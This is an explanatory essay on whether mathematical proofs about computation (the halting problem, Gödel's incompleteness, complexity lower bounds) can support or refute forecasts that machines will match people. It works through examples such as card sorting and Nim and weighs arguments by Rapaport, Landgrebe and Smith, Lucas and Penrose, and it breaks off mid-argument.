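# Whether mathematical proof can bear on predictions that computers will match or beat people

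## What a proof about computers states and what a forecast about people states

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many theorems about the limits of computers, some about tasks that no program can perform and others about tasks that every program performs slowly. Forecasters predict when computers will match or beat people at particular kinds of work. People have been using theorems to argue about such predictions since at least the 1930s, and they do it in two ways.

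Some people have claimed that mathematics has already proved that machines cannot match people. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computing machine can tell, for every formula of a standard logical system, whether the formula is provable. According to Copeland, in *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers*, the logician Kurt Gödel explained this result in a 1939 lecture and concluded that "the human mind will never be able to be replaced by a machine." Similar claims still appear. A Ukrainian news item, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), presented a closely related theorem of Turing's as a refutation of the technological singularity, which it described as the idea that self-teaching machines will end up solving every problem. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argued from a theorem about computing time that language models, the systems behind chatbots,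 cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Landymore covered it for the news site Futurism. His article, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, described it as a claimed proof of a ceiling that AI agents "will never surpass".

The other way is to argue that nobody should expect machines to match people because nobody has proved that they will. A related argument holds that human ability and formal proof are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure and nobody can derive conclusions about one from the other. A missing proof can also be used to defend AI. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport argues that nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that thinking lies beyond computation, so there is no known logical reason to expect AI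 to fail. He also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden's caution that failing to prove a claim true is very different from proving it false.

### What the theorems are about

A theorem is a statement proved from stated definitions and axioms. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of proof that David Hilbert introduced about a century ago. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". For example, it is a theorem that there is no largest prime number. A theorem holds for everything that fits its definitions, without exceptions or a margin of error, and gives no information about anything else.

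Most of the theorems in this dispute are about algorithms. Rapaport informally defines an algorithm as a finite set of instructions, each unambiguous to whoever or whatever carries it out, that accomplishes its goal in a finite time. Long division is an example that either a person with a pencil or a machine can carry out.

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Whether a whole number is even is decidable, since checking the last digit is enough. Copeland gives an undecidable example from Turing's work that looks easy: whether a given computer program in some language will ever output the character "#". Suppose a program D could answer this correctly for every program. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P's own text, without displaying D's output, and prints "#"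 exactly when D's answer is no. Whatever D answers about P is wrong, so D cannot exist. The better-known halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is undecidable for much the same reason.

Undecidability is a property of the whole class of questions, and many individual questions in the class are easy. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "#" will print it. An algorithm can also decide every question in some smaller classes. Copeland mentions that the problem Turing showed to be undecidable in general has a decidable portion, the monadic predicate calculus, which is the part of logic that deals with properties of single things but not relations between them.

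Other theorems concern how much work an algorithm needs for a task it can do. Computer scientists express this work as a function of the size of the input. Sikka and Sikka, for instance, put the work that a language model does on an input of N tokens (words or pieces of words) at roughly N² · d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a given model, doubling the input then quadruples the work. The content of the input doesn't affect this count. On their system, a small Llama model ran 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens.

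Many algorithms take longer on some inputs than on others of the same size. The worst case is the input of a given size that takes the longest, which need not be typical or occur in practice. For example, some sorting methods finish almost immediately on a list that is already in order but take far longer on a scrambled one. Their worst-case running time is the time they take on the scrambled list that slows them down the most.

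A task is intractable if no method can complete it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the input size, such as N² or N³. Writing out every string of k letters from a two-letter alphabet is intractable because there are 2^k such strings, so any method takes at least 2^k steps. For many problems of practical interest, nobody has a proof like this. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that NP-hard problems are intractable. The usual example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. A program that compares every route must check (n − 1)!/2 routes, or about 6 × 10^16 for 20 cities. But that number applies to one crude method, and a theorem about the task itself would have to cover every possible method.

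### What a forecast has to specify

None of these definitions includes a person, a year or a likelihood. But a forecast that computers will match people needs a task, a human baseline (the measured performance of a stated group of people on that task under stated conditions), a date and a probability. The first three are needed to check afterwards whether the event happened, and the probability shows how confident the forecaster was.

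Rapaport describes a way to set a human baseline for recognising cats in pictures. Researchers would show the pictures to a large random sample of people, count the correct answers, and use the result as the "gold standard" for a program. The people would probably not score 100 per cent, because some pictures are blurry, some cats are partly out of view, and it is debatable whether a baby tiger counts as a cat. So a program could match the human baseline and still make mistakes.

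Some of the best-known predictions about AI lack one or more of the four parts. In 1950 Turing described a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The prediction is quite specific about the task and conditions, but the 70 per cent is a score within the test, and Turing didn't say how likely the prediction was to come true. He first expected this by the end of the twentieth century, but in 1952 he said it would take at least a hundred years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. Rapaport counts a generation as 25 years, which gives a date of 1992. It is harder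 to say what would count as a compartment of intellect, or whose performance the machine would have to equal.

A forecast that computers will match people can mean that they will be human-level or that they will be human-like. A system is human-level at a task if it does as well as a stated human baseline, by any method. It is human-like if it behaves as people do, including making mistakes. In an example from Turing's paper, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a questioner asks an imagined machine to add 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The pause and the mistake make the machine human-like. A pocket calculator, which gives the right answer at once, is better than human-level at addition but is not human-like. AI researchers pursue both aims. Rapaport distinguishes work that tries to get a job done by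 any means from work that tries to model how people think. A theorem about systems that reproduce human behaviour, including errors, therefore does not automatically apply to a forecast about systems that do the same job equally well.

Something can also be possible in principle without anyone building it by a given year. Rapaport thinks that human cognition is probably computable, but he says this does not mean AI will succeed in our lifetime, "or even before the heat death of the universe". He compares the situation with chess. An algorithm could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game, but this would take more space and time than the universe contains. Computers play extremely strong chess anyway, because their programmers gave them an easier problem whose solution is good enough. Neither a proof that perfect play is computable nor a calculation that no machine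 could ever examine every continuation would have been a good guide to when machines would beat the best human players.

### A worked example: sorting a deck of cards

Suppose someone has to put a shuffled deck of 52 cards back into a fixed order, and can learn the order only by taking two cards at a time and finding out which comes first. How many comparisons does this take in the worst case?

The shuffled deck may be in any of 52! orders, which is about 8 × 10^67. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2^k different sequences of results. If two different starting orders gave the same sequence, the sorter would rearrange the cards in the same way both times and would get at least one of them wrong. The number of sequences must therefore be at least as large as the number of orders:

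2^k ≥ 52!, and so k ≥ log₂(52!) ≈ 225.6.

Comparisons come in whole numbers, so the worst case takes at least 226. The true minimum may be a little higher, as it is for 13 cards, where the same reasoning gives 33 but the exact answer is 34. A familiar method needs at most 249 comparisons for 52 cards. It takes the cards one at a time and finds each one's place among those already in order by repeatedly halving the range where it could go. Some decks need far fewer than 226. If the shuffle leaves the cards in order, 51 comparisons between neighbours are enough to confirm it.

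This derivation does not depend on who or what makes the comparisons, so the bound of 226 applies to both a child and a data centre. It also rules out some forecasts without any experiment. For example, a prediction that a machine will sort every shuffled deck with 200 comparisons is wrong, however good the hardware becomes.

But whether a machine sorts faster than a person also depends on how long each takes to make a comparison. Suppose a person makes one comparison a second, a robot arm needs five seconds to pick up and compare two cards, and a processor makes a million comparisons a second on a list in its memory. Then 226 comparisons take the person 3 minutes and 46 seconds, the robot almost 19 minutes, and the processor less than a quarter of a millisecond. The theorem is consistent with all of these rates, so the real ones have to be measured. Anyone making a forecast also has to choose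 the details: physical cards or a list in memory, the median time of a hundred adults or the time of the fastest person alive, this year's robot or one from 2030.

The theorem does not cover every way to sort the deck. Because a card's face shows where it belongs, a person can mark out 52 places on the floor and put each card directly on its own place, looking at each card once and comparing no pairs. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only sorting by pairwise comparison. Applying the figure of 226 to real people or machines requires the added claim that they sort by comparing pairs, which can be checked by watching them sort.

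### The bridge principle

The added claim in the card example is a bridge principle, a premise that connects a formal object in a theorem with real people or machines. Every argument from a theorem to a forecast needs at least one, whether or not the author writes it down.

The logician Yuri Gurevich makes a similar distinction in *The Sequential ASM Thesis* (1999). He writes that a theorem relates mathematical objects to each other and has a mathematical proof. A thesis relates mathematical objects to non-mathematical ones. It cannot have a mathematical proof, although experiments can support or undermine it and there may be good informal arguments for it. Turing's 1936 work contains one of each. His theorem is that no Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can work out for every formula of first-order logic whether it is valid. His thesis is that a function is computable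 exactly when some Turing machine computes it. The conclusion that no algorithm of any kind can work this out for every formula requires both.

Rapaport notes that some researchers, including Gurevich in later work, think they can prove Turing's thesis by first writing down axioms for the informal idea of computation. Rapaport replies that this moves the problem back one step, because someone must then show that the axioms capture the informal idea. He applies the same reasoning to "cognition", which is also an informal notion, so no theorem could establish by itself whether machines are capable of it.

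Bridge principles take different forms in actual arguments. Mind Matters' *Programmer* (2024), which introduces an excerpt from a book chapter by the programmer Winston Ewert, sums up the halting problem as "No computer knows when another computer will halt, though humans do." The last three words are a claim about people that is not part of Turing's theorem, and the conclusion that computers will never surpass the human mind depends on it. Gödel's remark of 1939 also needs a premise about what minds can do, and Copeland comments that Turing might have objected that the issue is not so simple. The argument in InternetUA's item instead needs a premise about the forecast, because the halting theorem conflicts with the singularity only if the singularity requires a machine that can solve every problem.

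Hartmanis and Stearns proved in their time-hierarchy theorem that some problems can be solved within one limit on computing time but not within a smaller one. Sikka and Sikka apply this to AI agents by adding that a language model performs only about N² · d operations, and that an agent built on the model has the same limit. They grant that several models working together can achieve more. They say they "intuitively" do not believe that models escape the limit by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they leave a rigorous analysis for later. The theorem is not about people, so comparing agents with people would require another premise about how well people do the same tasks.

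A definition can also link a proof about computers to a forecast about people. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is "accurate" if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is "trusted" if we assume it is accurate, and "human-level" if it always matches or exceeds human capability. The word "always" makes this last condition much stricter than doing as well as a measured group of people on a stated task. Anyone who uses the result against a forecast has to show that the forecaster meant these words in the same strict sense.

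Some arguments for impossibility rely on a survey of existing methods. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show this only in practice and only for current mathematical techniques. To conclude that nobody will ever succeed, they would also need the premise that no other techniques are possible.

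Anyone who demands a proof that machines will match people also assumes that only a theorem could justify such a prediction. Most forecasters do not accept this. They rely on scaling trends, which are measured relations between the performance of past systems and quantities such as computing power, and they have to make their own assumption that the trend will continue in systems nobody has built yet.

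## The argument that human ability and formal proof are incommensurable

Some people who reject the demand for a proof go further. They hold that proofs have nothing to contribute to the question, because human ability is not the kind of thing that mathematics describes. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof establishes statements only about formally defined objects.
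2. What people can do is not a formally defined object. It is a fact that researchers measure, about a population whose members and skills change.
3. Any statement that computers match people, or that they never will, is partly about what people can do.
4. Therefore no such statement is a theorem.

The first premise follows from the definition of a proof. The second is plausible for the same reasons that a human baseline is hard to choose. If researchers repeated the cat-picture test in another country or decade, they would probably get a different score. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, whom Rapaport quotes, raises the same difficulty about the claim that some machine could produce the same outputs as a human: "What sort of machine? What outputs? And what sort of human?" *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) similarly criticises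 one proof, which would need a precise definition of "human-like" behaviour to be repaired.

In its weak version, the argument is that a proof never settles the comparison alone, though it may help when combined with a measurement or another bridge principle. The strong version is that proofs are irrelevant to the comparison. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) come close to the strong version in *Are people smarter than machines?*, where they argue that whether machines can emulate human abilities is not a well-defined question.

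The strong version does not follow from the premises above. It also requires the premise that a theorem can imply something about people only if it contains a definition of people. Some simple games show that this premise is false.

### Nim and checkers

In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from several heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more objects from any one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. If the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 objects, the first player can beat any opponent by first reducing the heap of 3 to 1.

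The reason becomes clear when the heaps are in binary:

| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The binary sum used in Nim has a 0 for each column with an even number of 1s and a 1 for each column with an odd number. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum is 011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 010. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 changes 011 to 001, and the sum becomes 001 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 000.

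A position whose sum is zero is bad for the player who has to move. Any move changes exactly one heap, so it changes at least one of that heap's binary digits and makes the number of 1s in that column odd, which means the sum is no longer zero. The other player can always make it zero again. They find the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s, choose a heap that has a 1 there, and flip that heap's digit in every column where the number of 1s is odd. The leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. For instance, if the heaps are 1, 4 and 5 and the opponent takes the whole heap of 5, the first player cuts the 4 to 1. The opponent then has to take one of the two remaining objects, and the first player takes the other.

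The sum is also zero when no objects are left. The opponent always leaves a nonzero sum and so can never take the last object. There are only 12 objects, so the game must end within 12 moves, and the first player takes the last one.

This proof covers every human opponent without defining a human being, because it covers every legal move and a person playing by the rules can make only legal moves. Checkers is a less trivial example. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved the game with a very large computer search. If neither side makes a mistake, the result is a draw, so a program that plays perfectly cannot lose to anyone. "No person will ever beat this program at checkers" is a forecast about people, and it follows from a theorem without anyone having to measure a human baseline. The only bridge principle required is that the opponent keeps to the rules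 and the machine works properly.

A perfect checkers program cannot lose, but how often it beats people depends on how often they make losing mistakes. If they do so in one game in a hundred, the program wins one game and draws 99. The theorem doesn't include that rate. Two perfect programs could have different records against the same people, because one might exchange pieces and reach simple endings in which most opponents find the draw, while the other keeps the position complicated.

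Nim has the same gap when the program moves second. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only one of the 12 legal first moves wins. A player choosing at random would find it one time in 12, while someone who had learned the binary rule would find it every time. A researcher could learn how often a group of adults finds it only by asking them to play.

A defender of the strong version might reply that board games are special because their rules list every allowed move and define winning, while no such rules exist for translating a novel or running a company. This is a good reason to expect few theorems about those tasks. But the defender has then conceded the main point, because the obstacle is now the lack of a formal definition of the task, not of the people who do it. The earlier lower bound on comparisons for sorting cards applies to people because it requires only that the task be formally defined.

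### Whether "emulating" people is a well-defined aim

Maguire and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion by using "emulate" in a demanding sense. For them, a machine emulates people if it matches or exceeds human capacity, and simulates them if it imitates them with some finite degree of success. They argue that nobody can define emulation, for three reasons. Turing machines are ideal objects with unlimited memory, whereas nobody can be sure that a physical computer will never go wrong. The claim that Turing machines capture every rule-following method is a thesis, not a theorem. And people may have abilities beyond computation, as John Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's work, in which case nobody could write those abilities down for a machine to match.

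They then prove that questioning could not confirm even a well-defined ability. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a sealed box always answers correctly when asked if a number is even. The examiner knows the right answers and can choose each question based on earlier replies, but must eventually stop and give a verdict. An examiner who never passes any box will be wrong about a perfect one. So suppose the examiner passes some box after a thousand questions. Someone could build another box that gives the same answers except on one number the examiner did not ask about, which it gets wrong. The new box gives the same thousand replies, so the examiner wrongly passes it too.

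The proof is correct, but it is not specific to human intelligence and applies just as well to a pocket calculator or a child sitting an arithmetic exam. It also depends on the box being sealed, whereas a programmer who can read a short program for checking whether numbers are even may be able to prove that it works. According to Rice's theorem, no single method can do this for every program and every interesting property of what programs compute. But Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being intelligent or moral, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has them.

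Forecasters also don't need certainty. Suppose the examiner picks questions at random from those the machine will face in use, and the machine gets one in a hundred wrong. Its chance of answering all of a thousand questions correctly is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Maguire and colleagues accept this sort of reasoning. They say a test can give high confidence if its questions are unpredictable, varied and interconnected, so that nobody can pass without mastering the subject.

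It is harder to judge what passing a test reveals about other abilities. Maguire and colleagues recall that Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program dedicated to chess would defeat a champion, because he thought that playing so well required general intelligence. He imagined that a program that could beat everyone might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry, but chess turned out to have a more mechanical solution.

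In an earlier paper, *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* (2015), the same three researchers discuss a way to cover people in a proof without understanding them. They quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that a huge table could in principle list a person's response to every question anyone might ask. A program that looked up answers in the table would simulate the person. For conversations of up to 1,000 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space, the table might need about 27^1000 entries, or more than 10^1431. This is another counterexample to the strong version, because it shows that some program exists for any person with fixed responses and any limit on conversation length. It is useless for forecasting, though, because nobody could build the table.

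Maguire and colleagues end their 2020 paper by sorting questions about AI into those worth asking and those they consider ill-defined. They accept the question of whether machines translate better than the average bilingual person, but reject the question of whether machines translate better than humans in general, because humans as a group set the standard for correct language. They also agree that chess programs play better than any human, citing Komodo, whose Elo rating (a number calculated from a player's results) was above 3300, about 450 points higher than any human's. Under the usual formula, that lead means an expected score of about 93 per cent.

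Yet they reject the question of whether machines are now as good as humans at chess. People keep improving the programs, they argue, so humanity must know something about chess that any given program does not. They make the same argument about Go. AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, but within two years its developers had built AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original version 100 games to 0.

This argument is less convincing. Under it, people get the credit for whatever their machines do, so no result in any game could show that a machine had surpassed humanity. People can also improve a Go program without knowing more about Go, for example by finding a better way for it to learn. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which Maguire and colleagues cite, describes one such improvement, AlphaGo Zero.

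Their distinction is still useful for judging forecasts. They allow a comparison that is limited to particular people and conditions, as a human baseline is. So their objection counts against a prediction that machines will surpass "humanity", but not against a prediction that a machine will outscore the median of a thousand professional translators on a stated set of texts. They nevertheless conclude that the idea of machines superseding human labour is meaningless. This is hard to reconcile with their view that it makes sense to ask how soon machines will replace truck drivers, because an economist could ask the same question about every other occupation in turn.

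### What only a proof could show

Maguire and colleagues doubt that mathematics can establish much about the limits of machines compared with people. Rapaport, by contrast, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. He treats AI as the study of how much of cognition, including reasoning, perception and the use of language, is computable, and computability is a mathematical notion.

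The claim that no program can do a task needs more support than the claim that some program can. One working program is enough to show that the task can be done, but showing that it can't means ruling out infinitely many programs, most of which nobody has written. A long record of failed attempts doesn't rule them out. If it did, the weak chess programs of the 1950s would have established that computers cannot play chess well.

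Rapaport's point allows for pessimistic forecasts that rest on evidence rather than a theorem. Someone might predict that no machine will match a specified group of poetry translators by 2040, citing the pace of progress or the cost of good training data. That prediction could come true even if poetry translation is computable. Rapaport does not argue about physical limits on AI.

A proof of the kind he asks for would still need a bridge principle to connect its formal definition of cognition to what people actually do. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, suggest how a measurement might provide this connection. They define intelligence as a mathematical score, Υ, that is meant to apply to both machines and people. They say that if someone proved that no feasible machine could score above a certain limit, and people then scored above it, this would prove that people have "some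 incomputable element to their operation".

Their example is hypothetical, but it illustrates the weak version of the incommensurability argument well. The limit would be a theorem, the human score would be a measurement, and the conclusion would need both. "Prove" is a little too strong a word for the result, because any practical test would only estimate people's scores. The conclusion would therefore have a margin of error even though the theorem did not.

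### Inferring impossibility from the lack of a model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also doubt that mathematics can describe people, but they go on to predict that machines will never match people, and so reject artificial general intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* restates the argument of their 2022 book. They argue that computers execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that a human being in a natural and social environment is a "complex system". By this they mean roughly that it keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts. They say that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence, however fast the computer. They are materialists, so they do not claim that the mind contains anything non-physical.

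The formal part of their case is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over many parallel histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But over a long run a single player wins about half the rounds, so the typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with 100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average is 110.25, although three of the four results are losses.

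Landgrebe and Smith connect this with machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees similar performance on future examples only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example keeps the same probability. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic and never supply a fixed distribution, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee good results later.

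Even if this is right, it doesn't show that machines will fail, because a program can work well without a guarantee. Non-ergodicity does not always prevent accurate modelling either. In Peters's gamble the probabilities never change, so an observer could learn them from past rounds and correctly predict that most players will lose. Landgrebe and Smith say this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, their argument depends on their claims about those systems, because the definition of ergodicity is not enough to support it.

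Rapaport's objection that the book rules out only current techniques rests on a distinction between two meanings of "cannot be modelled". His Epistemic Cannot means that nobody currently knows a suitable mathematical method, and his Logical Cannot means that no such method could exist. He says that Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot but support it with evidence for the Epistemic Cannot. They give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility but offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They cite the opinions of leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to rule out a revolution in mathematics. Rapaport asks whether physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have argued against the possibility of calculus in the same way.

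Rapaport also rejects the premise that engineers can achieve human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software. He compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do. An imperfect model may also be enough. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that the important statistic is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, not whether they have none. People act on incomplete knowledge of a complicated world, and he sees no reason why a machine could not do the same.

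The Nim strategy supports Rapaport on a small scale, because it beats every opponent without a model of the opponent's mind. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that Nim has explicit rules and that their claim is about open-ended behaviour. The disagreement is then about whether good performance in open-ended settings requires a model of the whole person, and neither side has proved its answer.

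The 2026 paper uses the weak version of the incommensurability argument effectively against some optimists. One theorem that optimists cite shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem assumes a fixed function to approximate and does not show that training will find the right network. Other optimists rely on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10^26 particles. These are good reasons not to infer from the theorem or the principle that anyone will build a human-level machine, but they are not reasons to think that nobody will build one by another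 route.

Landgrebe and Smith are similarly careful about measurements. They discuss OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems try to fix real software problems. The auditors looked at 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the solutions had been in their training data. Prior exposure would make scores too high, while some of the flawed tests made them too low by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that audits of this kind weaken the case that machines have general intelligence, but do not show that it is impossible. They also predict that machines will fail on tests whose data developers constantly renew and keep out of training, which is an ordinary forecast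 that test results can count against.

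## Undecidability and the claim that people can do what machines cannot

Landgrebe and Smith offer no theorem that identifies a task people can do and machines cannot. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have tried to identify such a task using the incompleteness theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Their proposed task is to recognise that a certain statement about whole numbers is true.

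### The theorems of Gödel and Turing

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems. A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of inference that a program can apply, so a program can list everything F proves. In Peano arithmetic, the usual system for whole numbers, one axiom is x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the number after y. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the theorem, in a slightly stronger form due to Barkley Rosser, if F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement that F can neither prove nor disprove.

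Turing's halting theorem helps explain why. Suppose F proved only truths and could prove, of every program that never stops, that it never stops. Someone could then solve the halting problem by running a program on one computer while a second listed F's proofs. Either the program would stop, or the second computer would eventually print a proof that it never does. But no algorithm solves the halting problem, so if F proves only truths, it must fail to prove some true statements of the form "this program never stops".

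One of them is the statement "P never stops", where P is a program that searches F's proofs in order for a proof that P itself never stops. If P finds one, it stops, and otherwise it keeps looking. The statement "P never stops" can serve as the Gödel sentence of F, written G(F). Gödel's original sentence had a different form but works in the same way.

Suppose F proves G(F). Then P will find the proof and stop. But F can also prove that P stops, by listing the finitely many steps P takes. F therefore proves both G(F) and its negation, so F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), P searches forever, and G(F) is true.

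This reasoning is about finite lists of symbols, which arithmetic can represent as numbers, so it can be carried out within F, and F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which no consistent F does. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

A stronger system can often prove a statement that a weaker one cannot. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which adds reasoning about sets of numbers and can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on upwards, but none of these systems can prove its own consistency.

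### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F).
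3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mathematician's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

An engineer could respond by adding G(F) to the machine's axioms. Lucas replies that the improved machine corresponds to a new system, which has its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds Gödel sentences forever has one, because it must add them according to some finite rule. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and he then finds something it cannot do. In a 1990 paper quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he called the argument a schema for constructing disproofs, not a simple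 knock-down proof that minds are better.

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if F is consistent, then G(F)", and the machine can produce that statement too, because F proves it. To conclude G(F) itself, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. If F is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including G(F). P then finds the proof and stops, so G(F) is false. A person who answered "true" to every Gödel sentence would be wrong about every inconsistent system. In "Humans, Machines, and Gödel", a 2020 issue of *Studia Semiotyczne*, Stanisław Krajewski presents a general theorem that anyone who applies Lucas's method systematically becomes inconsistent.

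Knowing whether a system is consistent can be extremely difficult. Koellner's example uses the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never finds a counterexample. Suppose the hypothesis is added to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If it is false, a counterexample can be verified in Peano arithmetic, so the new system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the new system's axioms are true, so the system is consistent. A mathematician who could tell whether this system was consistent would therefore know whether the Riemann Hypothesis was true, which nobody knew when Koellner wrote.

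Lucas accepts that the formal result is conditional. To apply it to people, he claims that they can know their own reasoning is consistent. He admits that people contradict themselves, but compares this to a machine's occasional malfunction. He argues that people who notice a contradiction withdraw one side of it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove any statement. He adds that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all.

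These are good reasons to trust ordinary arithmetic, but they don't rule out a hidden contradiction in people's methods. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until logicians found that it was inconsistent. They repaired it, as his account would predict, but being willing to repair it had not helped them notice the problem beforehand. A general belief in human consistency would not be enough for step 3 either, because the mathematician has to judge whether a particular F is consistent from its description, and may not recognise it as a description of their own reasoning.

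### Turing's answer

Turing (1950) had already discussed this line of thought under the name "the Mathematical Objection". He considered asking a machine whether some other machine, described in a standard form, would ever answer "yes" to any question. If the described machine has a certain relation to the one being questioned, the one being questioned will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied briefly that every particular machine has such limits, but that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them.

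He did not think that this fully answered the objection. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine does. Someone who outdoes one machine on a question has not outdone every machine, since another may answer it correctly.

Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. On this view, a machine's failure on a single question, however trivial, is enough to show that they differ. But he conceded that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. He also allowed that engineers might one day build an artefact so complex that it answered Gödel questions correctly, although he would then call it a mind and not a machine. His conclusion is compatible with a forecast that computers will be human-level at translation, programming or nearly all of mathematics, because the forecast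 only requires them to match a human baseline, whereas his argument is about a complete model of the mind.

In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland (2008) finds a fuller answer in letters that Turing wrote to the mathematician Max Newman around 1940. Turing imagined machines that allow different sets of proofs, and intuition is needed to choose among them. Copeland suggests that, on Turing's picture, a mind is equivalent to some machine at each stage of its development, but not always to the same one. For example, a student who knows only Peano arithmetic has no proof that it is consistent, but she can find one after learning second-order arithmetic. Gödel's theorem would then show only that no single machine matches her at every stage.

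Copeland leaves open whether a computable rule governs the order in which mathematicians invent new methods. If one did, a single machine could follow the rule and reproduce every stage, and Lucas could ask about that machine's Gödel sentence. To show that the sentence was true, he would again need to know that the machine was consistent.

### Penrose's replies to his critics

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to find out what is true. An algorithm is sound if it produces only truths. Mathematicians could still be machines under this conclusion, because their algorithm could be unsound, or it could be sound without their being able to know it.

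In Penrose (1996), a reply to nine reviews of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, he tried to close these gaps. He complained that nearly all the reviewers had overlooked his main new argument. The exception was Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, who thought it more interesting than the older one. It asks a mathematician to reason as follows:

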